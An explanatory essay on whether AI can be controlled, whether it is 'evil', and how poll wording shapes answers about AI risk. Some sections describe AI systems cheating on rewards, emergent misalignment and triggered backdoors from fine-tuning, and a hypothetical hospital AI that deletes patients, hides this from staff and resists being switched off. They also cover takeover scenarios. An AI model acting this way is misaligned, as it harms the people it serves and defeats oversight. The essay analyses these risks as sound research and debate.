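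Russell describes a slower route in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. An office worker teaches an AI system to handle his work. Others do the same at every level of companies, governments and universities, until the systems run these institutions. People gradually become worse at the thinking they no longer do, and so rely on the machines even more. There is a little evidence for the loss of skill Russell describes. In one clinical study reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. That is a modest decline in one skill, and we can't conclude much from it about a whole civilisation.

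People can hand over a task and still keep control of it. Airlines leave much of a flight to the autopilot, but pilots keep practising so that they can take over. People lose control when nobody remembers how to do the work, or when anyone who takes it back will lose to a competitor who doesn't. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano similarly notes the risks of not using AI while other companies and nations do. Professional training and ordinary legislation can do a lot against gradual handover, but they would do little against a system that was already working to defeat its operators. Gradual handover can also make a takeover easier, because a hostile system would not have to seize the power stations and payment systems that people had already handed to AI.

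### Whether control is possible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI can never be fully controlled. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he illustrates four kinds of control using a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

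The further a designer moves along this scale, the less the passenger's words determine what the car does. At one end, humans can give foolish or malicious orders, and at the other they are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no option provides both control and safety. But many passengers would be happy somewhere in the middle, with a car that guesses sensibly and still obeys when they say "No, here." He replies that partial safety doesn't count as safety when humanity's survival is at stake.

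He put this more vividly in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast. A safe superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion, because it could never make a single mistake however capable it became and whoever attacked it. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the chance of a fatal failure is *p* each year, and the years are independent, then

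chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through a century and a 37% chance of getting through a millennium. Over a long enough time, even a tiny constant risk makes failure almost certain. But if people learned from experience and halved the risk every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed 0.2%. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise instead, because each new system will be more capable than the last. The argument also applies only to mistakes from which nobody can recover, and the agents' mistake in July was recoverable.

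In his paper, Yampolskiy quotes a good objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is not an optimist himself. Yudkowsky argues that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable either, which is true but leaves the question open.

His position is also narrower than the word "uncontrollable" suggests. He considers a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable and welcomes specialised tools that cure diseases. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and he told the podcast that not building something is "very easy". He is therefore optimistic that governments can enforce a ban, though he doubts that operators could control the technology. But a permanent ban would have to hold every year, in every country, without one fatal lapse, so his own calculation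 applies to the ban as well.

Russell's answer is to build machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, rather than giving them a fixed objective, as designers usually have. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote, sets out the reasoning in a mathematical model with one human and one robot. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or wait and give the human the chance to switch it off.

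Say the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which plans are good and stops the bad ones, the other two options are worth:

act without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, because the human has information it lacks. If the robot were certain the plan was good, both options would be worth 10 and it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

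Real humans make mistakes, and if the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than its own plans are, so a robot that is 95% sure of its plan defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. A follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. The example shows that uncertainty may not be enough. The case for deference weakens as machines come to know more than the people supervising them, which is when people would most want it to hold. The model also assumes that the robot's only aim is to give people what they want, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that in a real system.

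Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the problem will take this form. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time for audits, monitoring and limits on access. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

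On this view, the July incident was an industrial accident, after which the company improved its procedures. The Rutgers figures can support either side. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in under two years, which is not slow, but very few of them want to give those tools the final say on anything important. This view's weak point is its assumption that organisations will keep limiting what AI may do even when the limits cost money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition may push them to spend less on safeguards.

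### The warnings of November 2026

Christiano told his audience in Toronto on 9 November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". One reason he gave is that developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores, and systems trained this way increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Such systems already treat security measures as obstacles, and Christiano fears that later ones will treat people the same way. He also expects AI to take over AI research itself, so that each improvement speeds up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now manage about 40%.

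"High risk" is vague, and Christiano did give some numbers, though he said that any number would be a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he said that if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip, and that he hoped the real figure was much lower. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the host's summary that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This figure is easy to misread because it is an estimate of what AI could do. The chance that it would do so must be lower.

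Hinton told reporters that he had been scaring people by talking about ten years, but that Christiano's lectures had terrified him by suggesting it might take 18 months. He planned to tell European Union leaders this in Dublin that Friday. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), which quotes him, also gives his own estimate of a 10% to 20% risk that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity. The shorter timeline therefore has one source, even though both Christiano and Hinton have now announced it. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had objected in September that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". Christiano more or less concedes this about all such numbers, but the objection applies equally to anyone who is sure that the risk is close to zero.

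Hinton thinks people have kept machines in check by outthinking them, and that this will stop working once the machines are smarter, whenever that happens. When he said so at a conference in Las Vegas in August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticised "doomerism" and called AI a powerful tool that does harm if people don't use it in the right way. Both could be right, because Li was talking about how people use AI and Hinton about whether it will remain a tool. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, presents the exchange as a disagreement, which it was in tone.

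On 22 November, two days after the announcement that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, added his own warning about AI. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He rejected the idea that such systems are inevitable and that the only task is to make them safe, and said society should not accept a "handover" to AI. His claim is conditional, since somebody would have to leave the process unconstrained. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta's own work was part of the "default path"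 he wants the industry to leave.

Christiano's advice is probably to slow down now, until AI companies can manage what they are building. He doubts this will be easy, because a company that holds back a dangerous system also has to keep others from stealing it, and he does not think security at the leading laboratories is good enough.

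## What people mean when they ask whether AI is good or evil

The question of whether AI is good or evil can mean whether an AI system has bad intentions, whether its effects are bad, or whether the people who make and use it are bad. It is hard to pin down because speakers rarely separate these meanings. None of the November warnings depended on AI being evil. Christiano was worried about systems that chase high scores, and Wang about people handing over too much.

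The answers can differ within a single case. When a fraudster clones a young man's voice to rob his grandmother, the fraudster and the effect are both bad, but the software has no malice toward her. The landlord's agent described above may leave a family without a home although nobody at the firm wishes them harm. A system with a badly chosen goal might do good for years, as long as doing good happened to serve that goal.

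### How the readings get mixed up

Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that AI is evil because criminals used it to rob her mother. He replies that AI is only software and can't be evil. She is talking about AI's effects and he is talking about its intentions, so they don't disagree. He would be wrong to conclude that no new rules are needed, because banks and phone companies can do a lot about fraud whether or not the software has intentions. If AI later helped to find a drug that cured her mother, she could make the opposite mistake by deciding that AI is good and letting a chatbot choose the doses.

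Public figures also mix fear of AI with resentment of the people who control it. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* quotes Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, saying "We are summoning the demon", an image Elon Musk used in 2014. Bannon then says the fundamental question is whether "tech bros" or the American people will run the country. People who fear AI itself and people who resent billionaires can both applaud, but these are different problems, and voters can do something about billionaires.

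Vice President JD Vance mixed the readings in a Christian podcast in September 2026. According to Mitchell's *Vance Sees 'Really Weird, Dark Spiritual Energy' Around AI* (2026), he spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around some companies and of employees who apparently cried at a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. (Mitchell mentions a 2025 funeral for one of Anthropic's models, but fans held it.) Vance also told of a woman who used a chatbot as a marriage counsellor and found that it always took her side. Mitchell attributes the verdict "kind of satanic" to Vance, while the Los Angeles Times' *Vance talks about the end times and the attempted assassination of Trump* (2026) attributes it to the host, Bryce Crawford, with Vance agreeing. The complaint is about flattery, an effect that developers can measure and reduce, but the word "satanic" makes it sound intended.

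### Competence without malice

AI researchers usually reply that they fear a very competent system with the wrong goal, which could be dangerous without evil intentions. Stuart Russell has argued this for years, and Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that the real risk was competence rather than malice.

The argument's philosophical basis is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, which does not determine what the goal is. For example, a chess program that gets better at chess does not acquire a different goal as a result.

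Take a hospital that gives an AI system the goal of reducing the average waiting time for treatment. It has 100 patients on its list. Ninety of them wait two months, and ten with complicated conditions wait twelve. The average is

(90 × 2 + 10 × 12) / 100 = 3 months

Extra clinics could shorten every wait by a tenth, which would bring the average down to 2.7 months. Deleting the ten complicated patients from the list would bring it down to 2.0. If the average is all that counts, deletion is the better plan, and it is also cheaper. The system need not dislike the ten patients. They simply don't appear in its goal except as a large number. (People do this as well. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine National Health Service trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists.)

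Russell argues that when a goal covers only some of the things people care about, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extremes. More competence makes this worse, because a weaker system might never have found the extreme solution.

Next, the staff notice and want to put the ten patients back. That would return the average to three months, so a plan scores better if the staff never find out or can't change the list. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. A sufficiently capable system could therefore resist its operators and do terrible harm without any ill will.

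This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must hate people before it can endanger them. But orthogonality only concerns what is possible, not how likely developers are to produce a system with a bad goal. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a current one would almost certainly know that the hospital didn't want its sickest patients deleted. Still, the cheating that Christiano describes suggests that it might not act on that knowledge.

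The reply also largely leaves out the people involved. Somebody at the hospital chose the average as the target, and somebody gave the system permission to edit the list. Calling this "the wrong goal" makes it sound like an engineering mistake, when it may have been haste or meanness. The argument doesn't cover misuse either, since in misuse the goal is exactly the one the user had in mind. Russell himself does consider the developers. According to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, he said at a Vatican meeting in October 2026 that the leading companies are trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that success could well kill everyone on Earth.

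People also use the word "evil" for indifference. A factory owner who poisons a river to save money may feel nothing about the families downstream, and many would call him evil for that reason. So someone can accept every step of the researchers' argument and still call the result evil, but they can't infer from this that the machine meant to do harm.

### Is technology a neutral tool?

One view is that machines have no intentions, so any good or evil lies in their users. Mawyer, in *Over the Past Several Years, Here’s What We’ve Learned About AI*, a Christian newsletter, writes that a hammer can build a church or break a window and that AI is no different. But a few lines later he asks a question about AI that people rarely ask about a hammer: "what spirit guides it".

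The claim that technology is neutral is partly right. The same chatbot can explain drug interactions to a pharmacist and to a poisoner, and it would be odd to call it good in one case and evil in the other. But the historian Melvin Kranzberg thought the claim was incomplete. The first of the "laws" he published in 1986 was that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT, which Western countries banned because it harmed wildlife, while India used it to prevent an enormous number of deaths from malaria. In both places, the outcome depended on more than the intentions of the people spraying it.

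The political theorist Langdon Winner went further in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), arguing that a design can favour some people over others before anyone decides how to use it. His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. The planner Robert Moses supposedly built them low so that buses could not bring poor and Black passengers to the beaches. Later scholars have disputed that story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

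Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is stronger. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s onwards. It was so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Tens of thousands of farm jobs also disappeared. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The farmers who used the machine were only picking tomatoes, so asking whether they were good or bad would not have uncovered the problem.

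The marriage-counselling chatbot is a similar case. As far as anyone knows, the wife meant no harm and used the product as its makers expected. The trouble came from a design that rewards agreement. Agents are even less like a hammer, because they choose many of their own steps, and a user may not learn what damage they did until the next morning.

### Models that write like villains

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which made it harder to answer simply that AI lacks malice. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The exchanges contained nothing about ethics or politics.

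Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming and had another AI model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. The retrained model produced statements that AI should enslave humans, and it recommended dangerous quantities of sleeping pills to a user who complained of boredom.

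Training on 6,000 examples of secure code did not have the same effect. Nor did training on the insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for an innocent reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and what the examples imply about the assistant's character seems to matter. Somebody who quietly plants a flaw in a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model trained on human writing has learned which kinds of behaviour go together.

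The rate was much lower than 20% on a wider set of questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so some of the unevenness was there from the start. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that further training on just a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's good behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to give hostile answers only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

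Later that year, Anthropic published a way to measure a trait it called "evil". In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues instructed a model to answer a set of questions maliciously, and then to answer the same questions without malice. Each time, they recorded the numbers inside the network while it produced its text. They averaged each set and subtracted:

evil vector = average activity in malicious answers − average activity in the others

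If a model had only two internal numbers, which averaged (5, 2) in the malicious answers and (1, 2) in the others, the vector would be the difference, (4, 0), and only the first number would help identify malicious answers. Real models have thousands of these numbers. When Chen and colleagues added the vector to a model's activity, its answers became more malicious, and when they subtracted it, the answers became less so. They could also use the vector to find training data likely to make a model more malicious.

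The label "evil" describes what sort of text to look for, though it sounds like a diagnosis of the model. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which uses the same kind of vector, defines evil as actively seeking to harm and manipulate people "out of malice and hatred". Finding text that fits this definition doesn't show that there is any hatred behind it. The same list of personas includes "humorous" and "loser", the latter for someone who has suffered repeated setbacks, and steering a model towards "loser" isn't evidence that the model has suffered any.

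Whether these models have bad intentions therefore depends on what counts as an intention. In a thin sense, a system intends an outcome if it reliably chooses steps that lead to it and adjusts them when something gets in the way. Software can meet that standard, and researchers can test whether it does. In a fuller sense, an evil intention also involves understanding that the harm is wrong, and perhaps wanting it for that reason. None of these experiments tests for that. Betley's results mostly concern what a model writes, so they are limited evidence even of intention in the thin sense.

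They do change the researchers' reply, though. Developers can accidentally produce a model that behaves in a broadly hostile way, through training that seems unrelated to hostility. If the hospital put such a model in charge of its waiting list, the model could harm patients even if it didn't really hate them.

### Why people blame machines

Psychologists have an explanation for why people so readily talk about machines as culprits. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people online to compare the mental abilities of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear) and agency (the capacity to plan and exercise self-control).

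Judgements about who would deserve punishment for causing a death followed agency much more closely than experience. Respondents gave the robot some agency but very little experience. A machine therefore seems able to do wrong, at least a little, but punishing it would be pointless because it apparently cannot suffer.

Another study by Kurt Gray and Wegner, *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010), is about God but may bear on AI. Participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water rose. In some versions the flood only ruined lunch, and in others the whole family drowned. Some participants also read that a dam worker had caused the flood. People were most inclined to attribute the flood to God when the family died and there was no human to blame. Gray and Wegner argued that people understand moral events as involving both a victim and someone responsible, so when they see a victim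 they look for someone responsible.

An applicant whom the landlord's agent turns down is in much the same position as a reader of the story without the dam worker. She has been harmed, but she can't see the people who designed the system, bought it and set its rules. She has dealt only with an AI that writes in fluent sentences, so she would naturally blame it, which would be convenient for everyone else involved.

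People can also find machines disturbing without blaming them for anything. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Gray and Wegner found that people were more unnerved by a computer described as able to feel than by one described as able to plan. That unease may be part of why the funerals bothered Vance.

### Demons and the Antichrist

Some people mean the question about evil literally. Al-Sibai, in *More and More Christians Say AI Is Demonic*, reports that American evangelicals have broadly begun to embrace AI, while a growing number of Christians believe that demons are at work in it. The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, is one of the best known of these believers. Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* says he sees AI "not as invention, but as invocation". As quoted in RealClearReligion's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*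 (2024), he argues that anyone who believes demons are always trying to draw people away from God should expect them to use technology, since it is the best way to get our attention. The inference is fair if one grants the premise, but it would apply equally to television, and it gives no way to tell a demonic machine from an ordinary one.

Others connect AI with the Antichrist, an enemy of God in Christian prophecy who takes power before Jesus defeats him. According to a 2022 Pew survey cited in Correio Braziliense's *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026), about 40% of American adults think humanity is living in the end times, so these claims have a large potential audience.

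The claims are often more careful than the headlines. In *Is AI the Antichrist?*, the Californian pastor Laurie (2026) answers no, because he expects the Antichrist to be a real man. He thinks AI might play a part, though, and points to a passage in the Book of Revelation about an image that speaks and demands worship. His practical worry is that people who turn to a machine for wisdom and companionship are putting it in God's place, which he connects to another meaning of "Antichrist", "instead of Christ". A secular critic might make nearly the same complaint about people who use chatbots in place of friends or doctors.

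Christians themselves have objected that believers find candidates for the Antichrist in every age. Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?* cites the New Testament's reference to "many antichrists" and gives examples of past candidates, from the emperor Domitian to the pope, whom Martin Luther chose. The religion scholar Jeffrey Pugh told Correio Braziliense that his grandmother suspected Franklin Roosevelt. Later candidates included the Soviet Union and, for some Christians after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Islam. Pugh thinks people in each era project their own fears onto the story.

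The Antichrist story can't do much to settle a dispute over AI policy, because it can be used against either side. National Catholic Reporter describes the investor Peter Thiel as arguing that AI could help to bring about the Antichrist, while TIME's *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* says he suggested that the Antichrist might exploit hostility to AI.

Belief in a spiritual danger doesn't determine people's politics either. Mint's *AI has a god problem* describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, who told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". He also hopes AI will find cures for diseases, and agrees with President Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. Although his warning is about what AI wants, the dangers he describes come from people who might use it for surveillance or to misuse power.

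The British theologian N. T. Wright calls the Antichrist "a very American question" in The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). His own religious objection to AI is that God gave people responsibility for the world, and they have no right to pass it to a machine that offers to do everything for them.

Pope Leo XIV has made responsibility central to the Catholic position. In June 2025 he called AI "above all else" a tool and said that tools take much of their moral character from the intentions of those who use them, which is close to the neutral-tool view, according to Vatican News' *البابا لاوُن الرابع عشر* (2025). In his encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he also called for strong regulation and for developers to put the common good ahead of profit. He compared the present danger to the Tower of Babel, which people in Genesis built towards heaven for the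 sake of power and security.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo told AI experts at the Vatican that "Machines are tools, not persons". According to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, he said that AI systems do not feel joy or pain, and that giving them legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". Leo called AI a tool to stop people blaming the product instead of its human creators, whereas a company might use the same word to blame the customer.

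This argument doesn't depend entirely on Leo's view of what machines can feel. Even if an AI system turned out to have experiences, the applicant without a home would still need a person or a company that could pay her compensation. Leo asked that people be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and that those harmed by AI have remedies. The Associated Press's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that he thinks the ethical principles are already known and that the most urgent task is to find international institutions that can put them into practice.

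## How the wording of a poll changes the answer

Pollsters asked Americans versions of all three questions in September 2026. Researchers at Anthropic had just warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. From 13 to 15 September, Public First, a London firm working for Politico, asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Almost two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). From 16 to 18 September, YouGov asked 2,051 adults for CBS News whether they worried about AI harming people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would misuse the models.

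In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% called AI's impact on society negative and 11% called it positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

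A newspaper could therefore have put the share of alarmed Americans at 39%, 63% or 73%. The figures don't conflict, because Reuters and Ipsos asked people to judge what AI is doing now, Politico asked them to estimate a future risk, and Quinnipiac asked how they felt about a possibility.

### Four headlines from one question

Politico's question offered five grades of risk. 17% of respondents said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 15% thought it very small and 7% saw none, which leaves about 15% who chose none of these answers. An editor can add up the list to several different points:

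17% think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity

17 + 20 = 37% see at least a significant risk

17 + 20 + 26 = 63% see at least a moderate risk

17 + 20 + 26 + 15 = 78% see some risk

All four headlines would be accurate, and so would one saying that only one American in six expects the worst. Most outlets used the 63% figure, and some changed the verb. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported a judgement about risk as a fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate may be terrified, but may also be resigned to it or rarely think about it.

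The 63% majority depends on the 26% who chose "moderate", and nobody knows what they meant by it. Someone might call a 40% chance of rain moderate but also call a 2% chance of human extinction moderate, since most people would refuse to board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. The list also jumps from "moderate" to "very small", so people who thought the risk was small had to pick one or the other. If Public First had offered "small", some of the 26% would probably have chosen it, and the majority would have shrunk even though nobody's view of AI had changed.

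The political divide also depends on which answers a reporter counts. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives separate figures for people who voted for Donald Trump and for Kamala Harris in 2024. In each group, 17% thought destruction almost certain, so a reporter who used only that answer could truthfully say that politics made no difference. But 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters, so a reporter who counted both answers would find a gap of nine points.

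### Concern and likelihood

Quinnipiac's 73% looks hard to reconcile with an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll taken soon afterwards, in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In another poll earlier in the year, 27% of voters called extinction likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

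But concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect to have. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% thinks it very unlikely, but 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million, so it would be odd if that person weren't concerned. Quinnipiac's wording also made it easier to say yes, because the question was about future systems that "could potentially" be a threat. The same person could easily be among Quinnipiac's 73% and outside the 33%.

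A headline can easily turn a poll's finding about worry into one about expectation. CBS found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but CBS News titled its video report on the poll *Most Americans think AI will harm humans*. A parent can worry about a child crossing the road without thinking that the child will be run over.

The ABC poll also shows that people think some kinds of lost control are more likely than others. While 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Many more people therefore saw a high risk of the gradual handover that Stuart Russell describes than of extinction, although extinction gets more news coverage.

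### Harm to whom

People are more likely to give a negative answer about AI when a poll asks about its effect on society than when it asks about its effect on them personally. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally. The gap was wider in a University of Wisconsin survey, where 48.6% of Americans placed AI in the top two grades of risk for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

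Quinnipiac University had found the same thing about jobs. In its spring poll of 1,397 adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. Some of the unconcerned workers may be right, since a technology can eliminate many jobs while most workers keep theirs. But not everyone can be safer than average, so some are probably too confident about their own jobs or too pessimistic about other people's.

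The answer also depends on which use of AI the poll asks about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. In the first, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% a negative one. In the second, 6% expected a positive effect on personal privacy and data security, and 69% a negative one. Asking whether AI is good in general forces people to average these expectations, and each person may weight them differently. Someone waiting for a cancer drug, for example, would give medicine more weight than someone whose bank details had just been stolen.

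Bloomberg's headline *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) refers to Quinnipiac's spring poll, in which 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The headline is fairly close to the question, since people who expect more harm than good expect some harm, but it leaves out that they may also expect some good.

### The answers people can choose

Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose the humans while 33% chose the agents. The answers are useful for ranking the two fears, but they don't show that only a third of Americans are afraid of autonomous AI. People who fear both had to choose one, so someone who is very afraid of the agents but slightly more afraid of humans misusing AI counts only towards the 52%.

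CBS asked about misuse and autonomous AI separately, and majorities worried about each. Misuse came first in both the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, as it did among the Australian library users of the 1980s, so the ranking seems fairly solid. But fear of autonomous AI appears to be a minority view under Quinnipiac's wording and a majority view under CBS's.

A middle option makes an even larger difference. In September, Quinnipiac's respondents could say that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%) or more good than harm (34%), and 13% gave no opinion. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), respondents could also say that it does equal amounts of each. More than half of them did:

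| | More harm | Equal | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 53% | not offered | 34% | 13% |
| Gallup | 39% | 52% | 9% | not reported |

When a poll offers a middle option, most Americans no longer say that AI does more harm than good, but those who take a side lean further towards harm. They chose harm over good by about three to two in Quinnipiac's poll, which had no middle option, and by more than four to one in Gallup's, which had one. The middle option seems to attract mild optimists more than mild pessimists. Gallup's results could support both a company's claim that most people don't think AI is harmful on balance and a campaigner's claim that hardly anyone thinks it is beneficial.

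Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, so the extra option can't explain the whole difference. But other polls with a middle option show the same pattern. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, 16% expected mostly or entirely positive ones, and 27% expected an equal mixture. In Annenberg's summer survey, the figures were 39% negative, 18% positive and 35% equal.

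The way a poll handles "don't know" can also affect its results. Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers record that answer if somebody volunteers it, whereas an online poll can list it as an option. In Politico's online poll, 22% said they didn't know whether AI development should pause. When the ABC poll asked about AI's effect on society, 57% said bad and 42% said good, which left only about 1% for any other response. Americans are unlikely to be so unsure about one question and so decided about the other. Many of them probably had no firm view on either, and the ABC format required them to choose.

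### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may be polite, tired or unsure. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in the 1970s by giving opposite statements to two halves of an American sample. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions were more to blame. If nobody would have agreed with both statements, the two figures would have added up to no more than 100%. They added up to 117%, so apparently at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

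Eom and colleagues got answers that look similar when they surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. In that survey, 69.5% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended results, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. But these statements, unlike Schuman and Presser's, can both be true. People who agreed with both may simply be ambivalent, like the Canadians who had mixed views of computers in 1971.

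The rest of the survey gives some idea of how much acquiescence there could have been. Only 20.2% agreed that generative AI systems can distinguish right from wrong, so no more than 20.2% of the sample can have been agreeing with everything. In the worst case, all of them were. Taking them out leaves

harmful results: (69.5 − 20.2) / (100 − 20.2) = 62%

valuable results: (51.7 − 20.2) / (100 − 20.2) = 39%

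Most of the remaining people would still expect harmful surprises, but no majority would expect valuable ones. The worst case is unlikely, because it requires everyone who said AI has a moral sense to have been answering yes automatically. Respondents also rejected strong claims on both sides. Only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and about as many agreed that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of it. That looks more like mixed feelings than a habit of saying yes to everything.

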